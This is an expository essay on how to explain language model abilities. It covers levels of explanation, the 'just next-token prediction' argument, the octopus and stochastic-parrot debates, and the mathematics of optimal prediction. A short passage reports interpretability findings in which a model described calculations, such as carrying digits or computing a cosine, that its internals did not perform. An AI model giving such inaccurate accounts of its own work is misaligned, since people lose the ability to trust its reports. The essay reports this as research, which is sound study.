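Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this description would be useless on its own for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a specific context.

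Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a reason to expect cases like Putnam's throughout science. His example is Gresham's law in economics, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good". People have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description covering all of these payments would be "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of unrelated arrangements of matter joined by "or". A proper bridge law would also have to cover every kind of money people could invent. Fodor concluded that "monetary exchange" almost certainly matches no category in physics, even though every payment is a physical event. Philosophers call such a category multiply realisable.

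Addition is multiply realisable too. A child with a pencil, a mechanical till and a language model can all add, though they have very little in common physically. It is easiest to describe what they share in terms of arithmetic. Fodor still thought the main point of reduction was to show the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and he expected the lower-level science to explain the exceptions. For example, a worn gear can explain why a particular till gives the wrong total, which the theory of addition can't do.

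### Several correct answers to one question

The best level of explanation depends on what someone wants to know, because "why does it do that?" can mean several things. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, separated four questions in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963). Suppose someone asks why a male songbird sings in spring. One answer gives the function of singing, which is to attract mates and keep rivals away. Another gives its evolutionary history, in which the bird descends from ancestors that sang. A third describes its development, in which the young bird listened to adults and practised. The last describes the mechanism, in which longer days change the bird's hormone levels, which affect the parts of its brain that control song. All four answers can be true at once, so finding the hormonal mechanism doesn't refute the explanation that singing attracts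 mates.

The same four questions apply to language models, even though the comparison between training and evolution has limits. An ability's function is how it helps lower the loss. Its history includes the earlier designs that developers built on and the human writing that became training text. Its development is the course of the training run, and its mechanism is the computation in the finished network. The objective bears most directly on function, but it is also part of any account of development, because every change to the weights in pretraining is computed to lower the loss.

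David Marr (1982), who studied vision in people and computers, made a different division. He illustrated it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. The top level, the problem, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits the rules people accept for a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying in two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr says these rules together define addition.

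The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it uses. Most cash registers use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical implementation, such as gears or transistors. A child may follow the same algorithm as the cash register using a brain instead of wires.

Marr called the levels "only loosely" coupled and warned against answering a question at the wrong one. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The flipping also depends on something in the brain, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid cubes. Later in *Vision*, Marr asked whether the levels are really independent and answered "Not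 really", because the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware, though the problem alone doesn't determine it.

McCoy and co-authors have used Marr's top level to predict where language models will do badly, but language models differ from the cash register in what they were built to do. The makers of the cash register built it to add, whereas the developers of a base model trained it to predict text, and addition is useful for that only because some of the text contains sums. The question "What problem does it solve?" therefore has two answers for a base model, prediction and addition, and the second follows from the first only given facts about the text.

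### Why a model answers 95

Suppose someone asks a language model for 36 + 59 and it answers 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, does sums like this. There are at least four correct explanations of why the model answers 95.

The training objective offers this explanation of a model's ability to add: pretraining changed the weights to lower the loss, and the loss on a correctly written sum is lower when the network gives more probability to the right total. This explains why training would favour an ability to add over random guessing. It doesn't establish whether training will produce that ability, since small GPT-3 models had the same objective and could hardly add three-digit numbers. It also doesn't specify a method, because a memorised table and a general procedure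 would have the same loss if they produced the same probabilities. For a commercial model, the explanation is also incomplete because post-training changed the weights too.

The training text explains why the model answers 95 instead of 85, because people who write down sums usually get them right. If most of the sums on the web were wrong in the same way, the same objective would have favoured the wrong answer. But we can't tell from the text whether the model remembers the total or works it out. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to memorise, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so memory becomes a less likely explanation as the numbers get longer.

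The answer by mechanism describes what the network computes when it receives the question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path in the network estimates the rough size of the total while another works out its last digit, and the network combines the two. If the rough estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the total has to be 95. The network therefore doesn't look up a memorised total or carry digits as taught in school. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which Anthropic suggests it may have learned from explanations that people wrote. The mechanism doesn't explain why training produced these two paths, or show whether other models use the same ones.

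The hardware explanation is that chips in a data centre multiplied and added a very large number of binary numbers to produce the probabilities. This explains how fast the answer came and how much electricity it took, but it hardly explains why the answer was 95, because the chips would have done their arithmetic just as reliably if the model had answered 94. A developer who moved the weights to another kind of chip would also expect the same total.

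These answers are compatible. Someone who says "it answers 95 because it learned to predict text" has correctly explained the answer by the training objective, but has not explained the mechanism that produces it. Millière and Buckner make a similar point, writing that just looking at the learning objective, the network's design or its weights won't reveal how a model does difficult tasks.

### Four tests for an explanation

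Whether the objective explains a particular ability therefore depends on what someone expects from the explanation. Four questions separate the main possibilities:

1. Could someone have derived the ability from the objective in advance? (the derivation test)
2. Would the ability change if the objective changed? (the substitution test)
3. Does the objective distinguish this system from others trained on it? (the comparison test)
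4. Does the explanation show where to intervene? (the intervention test)

The derivation test adds to Nagel's standard the requirement that the derivation be made before the result is known. An explanation constructed after seeing a result may fit the opposite result just as well. Yudkowsky discusses someone who says "because of heat conduction" when the side of a metal plate nearest a radiator feels cooler than the far side. Anyone who would say the same if the near side felt warmer has learned nothing from the phrase. Similarly, "it was trained to predict text" seems to explain why a model can add, but Bender and Koller had expected any model trained that way to fail at addition. People drew opposite conclusions from the same objective, so the objective alone was not a reliable basis for predicting whether a model could add. A derivation can also use facts about the text and the network,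 as long as whoever makes it states them beforehand.

The substitution test comes from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. As Millière and Buckner put it, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. To apply this to training, a researcher would train the same network on the same text with a different objective, such as filling in missing words in the middle of a passage. If the new model couldn't add, next-token prediction would have made a difference. If it could add equally well, next-token prediction might still have produced the ability in the first model, but something the two objectives share, such as the need to capture regularities in the text, would explain it better. Similarly, the material of Putnam's peg doesn't matter as long as it is rigid.

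Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but it fails the comparison test because it doesn't explain why one house burned and the one next door, which also had oxygen, didn't. Similarly, the training objective can't by itself explain why the largest GPT-3 model was far better at three-digit addition than the next largest, since both had the same objective. Lugg discusses a similar problem in genetics, where the philosopher David Hull suggested that one molecular mechanism can produce different visible traits. Lugg answers that biologists may be able to remove the problem by describing the mechanism fully enough to include whatever differs between the cases. Someone defending the objective can do the same by adding the network's size or the training text to the explanation. That fuller explanation may well be right, but the added facts are then what explain the difference.

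An explanation passes the intervention test if it helps someone change the behaviour on purpose. Millière and Buckner count this among the advantages of knowing a mechanism. In an Anthropic experiment, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Knowing the objective also suggests interventions, though less precise ones. If a model often failed on sums that require carrying, a developer could add more of them to the training text, or train for longer. But the developer couldn't tell from the objective which part of the network produced the errors.

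Whether a training objective explains an ability depends on which fact about the ability needs explaining. Changing the objective might destroy a model's ability to add, which would make the objective a cause of that ability. But the objective wouldn't explain why a large model adds well and a small one trained on the same objective can't.

### Explaining and explaining away

Even if an explanation passed all four tests, and someone could follow every step from the loss and the text to the weights and then to 95, this would not prove that the model can't really add, though some people would think it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) deals with the general form of this mistake. It answers John Keats, who complained in his poem *Lamia* that "cold philosophy", meaning science, would empty the air of spirits and the mines of gnomes, and "unweave a rainbow". Yudkowsky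 replies that science explained away the gnomes by showing there were none, but the rainbow it explained is still there.

The difference is what causes people to believe in the thing. Yudkowsky believes that he is wearing socks because light bounced off his socks and reached his eyes, so a full explanation of the belief includes the socks. A full explanation of why a traveller in the desert sees a mirage of a lake includes no lake.

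An apparent ability can turn out not to be real. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to small, involuntary movements that people made when he reached the right number. This explained the arithmetic away, since it accounted for his correct answers without his working out any sums.

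Anthropic reports one case of each kind in a language model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signs of the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem involved the cosine of a large number, the model's output sometimes reported a calculation that they found no trace of. This suggests that the calculation never happened but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the network computes.

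Explaining how a model adds 36 and 59 doesn't show that it can't add, just as explaining a rainbow doesn't make the rainbow unreal. The explanation describes a process that takes in two numbers and produces their sum. If a complete account in simpler terms were enough to make an ability unreal, cash registers couldn't add, and a complete neuroscience would show that people can't either. Yudkowsky blames the word "mere" for the impression that explaining something makes it unreal. A belief can be the "mere" result of nerve impulses and still be a result of the facts.

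A reductive explanation can still count against a particular claim about an ability. The mechanism Anthropic found shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add 36 and 59 by carrying digits as children do at school, which matters if that is what someone means by "adding". If they mean that the model reliably gives correct totals for sums it hasn't encountered before, they need to test it on new sums, and how it learned to do them doesn't affect the result.

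## The argument that a model is "just" a next-token predictor

Many people do infer from a language model's training that it can't really add, reason or understand. The inference usually appears as a slogan. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that chatbots have minds, collect examples such as "autocomplete on steroids" and "just spicy autocomplete". Written out in full, the "just" argument has four steps:

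1. Developers trained the model only to predict tokens.
2. So predicting tokens is all the model does.
3. Predicting tokens requires no understanding or reasoning.
4. So the model doesn't understand or reason.

Someone can accept the first three claims without accepting the last. The subject in Shannon's guessing experiment understood English, even though the only task was to guess the next letter and a table of letter frequencies would have got some of the guesses right without any understanding. The conclusion follows only if "all the model does" means that the model contains nothing beyond the minimum that prediction requires. The training objective can't show whether that is true, because the score depends only on the probabilities and not on how the network produced them.

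### The claim about training

Developers train base models only to predict tokens, but most commercial chatbots also go through post-training, which adjusts the same weights to satisfy human raters or to raise some other score. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, an influential paper on how to describe these systems, Shanahan (2022) notes that his main point holds for fine-tuned models too. A fine-tuned model's output still has the same form, a probability for every possible next token, but the word "predict" fits it less well. A base model's probabilities estimate how a text from the training distribution would continue, while a chatbot's also reflect which replies the raters preferred.

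A post on the forum LessWrong, *The role of philosophical thinking in understanding large language models*, describes typing the single word "story" into ChatGPT and getting a whole story, which on one occasion began "Once upon a time in a quaint village". The author doubted that any statistical model of English would continue the word that way, and assumed that the software around the model was interpreting it as a request. Post-training is a more likely explanation, since it makes a model respond to requests instead of continuing documents.

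The argument's other steps still need to be tested on a model for which its claim about training is true. GPT-3 is such a model, because it had only been pretrained when it added three-digit numbers.

### From training to behaviour

A product can do things its makers didn't optimise it for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give the example of WD-40, a spray developed to displace water from machine parts. It is also a good lubricant, although the company doesn't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose.

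A language model outputs only token probabilities, but many different computations could produce the same probabilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less impressive terms, such as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

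Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument can be valid if it comes with evidence that the system, described in those terms, can't do the thing in question. For example, a piano can't make a held note swell because the hammer has already left the string. This argument works because it connects the mechanism to the limitation. The "just" argument needs a similar connection between predicting tokens and lacking understanding, which its third step is supposed to provide.

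Cappelen and Dever make the same objection with simpler examples. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They think "just" is mainly rhetorical. Calling the bill "just dyed linen and cotton" fools nobody because everyone is sure of its value, but people are less sure what properties a chatbot has, so a dismissive description can sway them.

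They also consider a version of the argument with an extra premise, that the model's text-predicting features fully explain everything it does. They answer that nobody knows how to give such an explanation for language models, or for brains. They add that this version begs the question. If the facts to be explained include the model's understanding of questions, the sceptic has admitted that it understands them. If those facts don't include it, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model doesn't understand questions.

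This second answer overlooks that a sceptic can describe the facts neutrally, as the text a model produces in response to each input. Pfungst explained Clever Hans's taps in this way, without first assuming that the horse couldn't do arithmetic. But his explanation was detailed enough for him to predict when the horse would fail. Someone who says only that a model predicts tokens hasn't given a comparably detailed explanation, so Cappelen and Dever's first answer still holds.

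Pointing out a fallacy also leaves a sceptic's more specific claims unanswered. Cappelen and Dever quote the writer Cal Newport, who said that ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time". In the same passage, Newport said that ChatGPT has no model of its surroundings and no memory of past conversations. Whether those claims are true doesn't depend on the word "just", so they have to be checked directly.

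Whether a system can do something may depend on the product rather than the network. A chatbot can remember past conversations if the company stores them and adds them to the prompt. Lin gives a clearer example in GeneGPT, a system that connects an OpenAI model called Codex to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Codex was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens formed database queries. Describing the network as a token predictor was therefore accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the whole system could do.

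### Number-crunching, functions and two specialised models

Grzankowski and colleagues ask why a reductive description of a language model should stop at tokens. The computer is multiplying and adding numbers, some of which stand for words. If a system "really" does only what happens at its lowest level, then a language model doesn't even predict tokens.

Developers optimised the system to predict tokens, which is a natural reason to call it a token predictor and not just a number-cruncher. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, but point out that developers go on to optimise chatbots for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same standard chatbots have become question answerers and advisers. They compare this to Play-Doh, which was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children began to play with it, and the company started selling it as a toy and added colours and moulds. Grzankowski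 and colleagues say that it became a toy because its makers optimised it for the new use. On their view, WD-40 is still just a water displacer, because widespread use on hinges isn't enough to change what it is.

This is a good reply to someone who insists that tokens are the one correct level of description, but it is weak evidence about abilities. WD-40 lubricates as well as it would if lubrication were its official function. A change of function also doesn't show a change of mechanism. The first Play-Doh sold as a toy was the same substance people had used to clean their wallpaper. Post-training might build new computations into a network or only make it use existing ones more often. The chatbot would have the same new function in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the network to find out which had happened.

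The reply also doesn't apply to base models. By Grzankowski and colleagues' standard, GPT-3 was just a next-token predictor, yet it could add. And a sceptic can accept that a chatbot's function is to answer questions but deny that it understands the answers, just as few people think a cash register understands arithmetic, even though its function is to add.

Their other argument compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first can list who pitched no-hitters (games in which the opposing team gets no hits) in the 1970s, but it is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference and fails the previous section's comparison test.

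A sceptic has an easy response, which is that the two models learned from different texts. One predicts the words of people who write about baseball, and the other predicts the words of people who write about baking. The example therefore shows that the objective is an incomplete explanation, but it doesn't show that either model has anything beyond statistics about words. Grzankowski and colleagues think the missing part is a network of learned associations among tokens, which lets a model assemble whole paragraphs that make sense. Most sceptics would agree that models have that. The paper's conclusion, that language models are next-token predictors that also map such networks, is correspondingly modest, and it leaves open whether they are sensitive to meaning. (Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the "just" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution.)

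### Parrots and predictors

Calling a language model a "next-token predictor" describes its training and output, while calling it a "stochastic parrot" denies that it has access to meaning. People often use the two phrases interchangeably. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the second phrase for a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that neither claim obviously implies the other. A system could in principle use meaning to predict words, and real parrots imitate sounds without predicting anything.

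Grzankowski and colleagues also suggest that if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could be an existential threat, or anything more than a clever gimmick. But a system can do damage without understanding anything. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

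Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that models lack meaning. They point out that people who read a text automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and something to communicate, even when there is no such person, and they conclude that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". They say the text can't be based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

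The first half of this argument explains why fluent text is poor evidence of understanding. The second half is an inference from what the training data lacked to what the model must lack, and it needs more support than it is given. Grammatical rules weren't labelled in the training data either, yet Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a good deal about grammar, such as which verbs agree with which subjects. They would reply that grammar is a pattern among words, whereas meaning connects words to something outside language.

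### The octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the purposes people use expressions for, such as getting someone to open a window. In their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. They argue that a model cannot learn which intent goes with which expression, because its training text contains only the expressions.

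They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

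The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well accept this reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't say anything useful.

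The story supports the "just" argument less than people tend to think. The octopus fails with the bear because it can no longer predict what B would say. So predicting well in a new situation requires understanding here, which contradicts the third step of the argument. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They contrast this with John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Searle assumed that the imitation could be perfect and argued that there would still be no understanding. Because the octopus fails for lack of understanding, someone who relies on the story can't also dismiss every success as mere prediction.

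This makes Bender and Koller's position easier to test. They gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" That is weak evidence about later models, especially since the paper's forecast about arithmetic failed quickly. The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, while GPT-3's training text described ropes, coconuts and bears in many ways.

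Bender and Koller could answer that more text is still only form. If they define understanding as requiring a connection that no amount of text can provide, no test result could count against them. But their view would then no longer imply that a model will give bad advice about bears.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take no strong view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what people will say about it. But the story doesn't specify whether the octopus has an internal state that stands for the catapult and affects its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, much as scientists infer microscopic causes from patterns they can observe. They admit that direct evidence of explicit hypotheses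 in language models is limited.

They also question whether text is cut off from the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes a model's internal states, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model. A barometer represents a coming storm even without a causal chain from the storm to the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Many current models also take in images, which gives them a source of information about the world that the octopus lacked. This limits how many systems Bender and Koller's argument covers, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about text alone.

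### Knowing about Burundi

Shanahan's paper is mainly about knowledge and belief. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob knows he is talking to a person who wants to learn something, and he could check a map, ask somebody else or think it through. The network on its own, which Shanahan calls the "bare-bones" model, only provides probabilities for what comes next.

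Shanahan distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour from knowing where Burundi is. He compares the first to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme. Someone can know which word comes next, but it makes no sense to say that they know *that* twinkle twinkle little. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

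Shanahan is right that these are two different things to know, but having the first doesn't mean a system lacks the second. A geography teacher, for example, knows both. Shanahan considers the possibility that training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve words such as "knowledge" and "belief", but replies that the mechanisms, "whatever they are", can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, since the network has no external reality to check it against. The network's inability to check doesn't show that true and false sentences produce the same internal states. A difference between those states would help with prediction wherever writers tend to get their facts right, and researchers can look for one.

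*Talking About Large Language Models* says that a bare-bones model doesn't "really" know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", which sounds like the "just" argument. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he never meant to take a reductionist position and wishes he had worded such sentences more carefully. He would also now prefer to say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it.

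He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He thinks its original use is for creatures that change what they say and do after finding something out. A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. A system that accepts images comes a little closer to this, and one that controls a robot comes closer still, so "belief" needs fewer caveats for these systems. This argument depends very little on the training objective. It would apply equally to a text-only chatbot trained in a completely different way, and adding a camera would weaken it even if the objective stayed the same.

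Shanahan also concedes that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems", in a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote from the later published version. This damages the "just" argument. Either predicting tokens sometimes involves reasoning, or solving these problems doesn't require reasoning. In both cases, it would be a mistake to infer from how a model was trained that it will fail at new reasoning problems.

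### Whether understanding could help with prediction

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, objects to inferring understanding from a model's behaviour. Developers train language models on large amounts of text to exploit statistics about which words and phrases occur together. Titus calls the result "meaning-semblant behavior", which resembles what a person might produce, and denies that such models have semantic understanding. The worry is reasonable because the people who wrote the training text mostly knew what they meant. Their understanding affected which words appear together, so a system that reproduced those patterns could sound as if it understood without doing so.

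Some argue that models can't represent the world because training never required them to. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that human thought also involves a great deal of pattern recognition, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. This isn't very convincing, since people learn from much more than text, and Bender and Koller's objection was about learning from text alone. Goldstein and Levinstein also list abilities that aren't specified in the training objective, such as in-context learning. These show that a model isn't limited to the abilities specified in its objective, but a sceptic can call them more elaborate pattern matching. Calling them "emergent", as Goldstein and Levinstein do, doesn't rule that out.

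Their best reply is that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. Some understanding of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They draw on a philosophical theory that an internal state represents whatever it was selected to keep track of. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with these states caught more flies. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but it still produced states that represent prey. If training similarly favours internal states that keep track of what a text describes, then training a model to predict text is a reason to expect it to have such states.

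But a model hasn't necessarily acquired understanding just because understanding would help it predict text. It may predict a physics textbook fairly well by remembering other textbooks, and small improvements in grammar or style might reduce the loss more easily. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also rely on experiments that look for internal representations in trained networks. These experiments can support their conclusion with evidence about what a model learned, which reasoning about the training objective can't provide.

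### The opposite error

The failure of the "just" argument doesn't show that language models understand anything. Likewise, knowing that Michael Jordan is more than a basketball player doesn't tell us what else he is.

According to Lin, some people mistakenly take next-token prediction as proof that a model merely manipulates symbols, while others mistakenly take a model's fluent, personal style as evidence of a mind. Lin thinks current models have "functional understanding" in limited areas, meaning they can use information appropriately across tasks, but lack human understanding, which depends on a body and experience. A person can accept that models have functional understanding without having a view on whether they lack the human kind.

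Cappelen and Dever go much further. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Sceptics will object that this observation assumes what is in dispute, the same fault Cappelen and Dever found in the improved "just" argument. They discuss this objection in the book, but a reader who doubts that ChatGPT understands the question will probably also doubt that anyone has observed it doing so.

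Good answers alone don't show that a model is intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose builders had stored a suitable reply to anything a person might say to it. It would converse like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it would only be looking up replies. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a Blockhead and testing it against the evidence. They take the hypothesis seriously because neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples. But they think the evidence refutes it, because language models can combine patterns from their training text in new ways.

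Bender and Koller describe a real case in which a high score was misleading. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments. Niven and Kao (2019) added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

Failures can also mislead. Cappelen and Dever note that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds. A wrong answer shows that something went wrong on that question, but learning more requires looking at the pattern of errors.

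Goldstein and Levinstein reject all the sceptical arguments they consider, but still call the evidence about whether language models have beliefs and desires inconclusive. They think there is a strong case that models represent the world internally. It is less clear whether models also have goals of their own. Coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software, can make a plan and follow it through many steps. But the user sets the goal, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Slightly rewording a prompt can also make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a single, stable set of aims.

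## What accurate prediction requires in principle

Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that representing the world could be one means of predicting text. Some people make the stronger claim that predicting text really well requires modelling whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model can't predict tokens well without understanding the "underlying reality" that produced them. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape the statistics of text, so he expected a good enough predictor to learn about those too.

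### The detective novel and the list of primes

In Sutskever's best-known example, a model has to predict the next word on the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the criminal. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes him telling Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in 2023 that predicting this word requires "a fair amount of reasoning" about the characters, their intentions and the clues. Choosing the name that appears most often in the book would usually give the detective's name instead of the criminal's.

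Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, added that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. Anyone predicting the list sees the product first and has to factor it. Likewise, scientists report results they could not have predicted, and journalists report events that have already happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post, gives the example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to record what happened to each patient, but a predictor would do better if it understood the disease.

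These examples show that abilities the writers lacked could still help to predict their text, which answers the common argument that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that the training task is harder than being a human, which he called "naked mathematical truth". Commenters objected that neither task has a fixed level of success. Predicting text about as well as a typical person could is easier than predicting it almost perfectly, and people also vary in how well they do human tasks. The defensible claim is that the loss can still fall after a model reaches human ability. This doesn't establish that training will get a model that far, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT obviously wouldn't learn to factor large numbers.

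### The lowest possible loss

The mathematical part of the argument is short. Take one context, such as the opening of a sentence. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in text from the training distribution, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The model's expected loss in this context is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. The first term is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

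Suppose a text lists the results of fair coin tosses, and the model assigns "heads" a probability of 0.8 and "tails" 0.2. Its expected loss per toss is half of −log 0.8 plus half of −log 0.2, or about 0.916 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of a fair coin is about 0.693 nats, and the remaining 0.223 comes from the model overestimating the probability of heads.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the true conditional probabilities in every context that the training distribution can produce. Cao and Vempala use the fact that when two models predict the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences per token. Developers can compare losses to tell which model is closer to the source,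 but they can't tell how close it is without knowing the entropy of the text, which nobody knows exactly.

This result doesn't apply to contexts that never occur in the training distribution, so it gives little support to Sutskever's suggestion that a model could exceed human performance by predicting what an imaginary person with far greater mental ability would do. A good predictor might extrapolate sensibly to such a person, but even a model with the lowest possible loss could extrapolate badly, because the loss isn't measured on any text by that person.

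### A source with a hidden phase

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate what the best prediction involves with a source that repeats three steps forever. It emits 0, then 1, then a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who knows these rules but starts observing at an unknown point has to work out which step comes next.

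At the start, each phase has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The fixed-0 phase can't have produced it, the fixed-1 phase always produces a 1, and the random phase does so half the time. So the symbol came from the fixed-1 phase with probability 2/3 and from the random phase with probability 1/3. The random phase follows the fixed-1 phase, and the fixed-0 phase follows the random phase, so the next phase is random with probability 2/3 and fixed-0 with probability 1/3.

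Suppose the second symbol is also 1. The fixed-0 phase can't produce a 1, so this symbol was the random bit, and the next symbol must be 0. The table shows the observer's probabilities after these and two other sequences.

| Symbols seen so far | Next phase is fixed 0 | Next phase is fixed 1 | Next phase is random | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
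| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each set of probabilities over the phases is a belief state. If η is the row of current probabilities, the general rule for updating it after seeing symbol x is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the chances of emitting x while moving from one phase to another. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The update applies Bayes' rule to the observed symbol and then moves the probabilities forward one step.

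Tracking the phase greatly lowers the loss. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats per symbol. Using the previous symbol reduces this only to 0.64. An observer who knows the phase has a loss of zero on two symbols out of three and 0.69 on the random bit. The average is 0.23, which is the lowest any predictor can achieve.

The last two rows of the table give the same prediction for the next symbol, but a next-token predictor that treated them as the same would do worse one step later. Suppose a 0 follows in each case. After 1, 0, 0 the next symbol must be 1, while after 0, 1, 0 it must be 0. To predict every next symbol as well as possible, a predictor must keep track of any difference in the past that affects the future, even one that doesn't affect the very next symbol.

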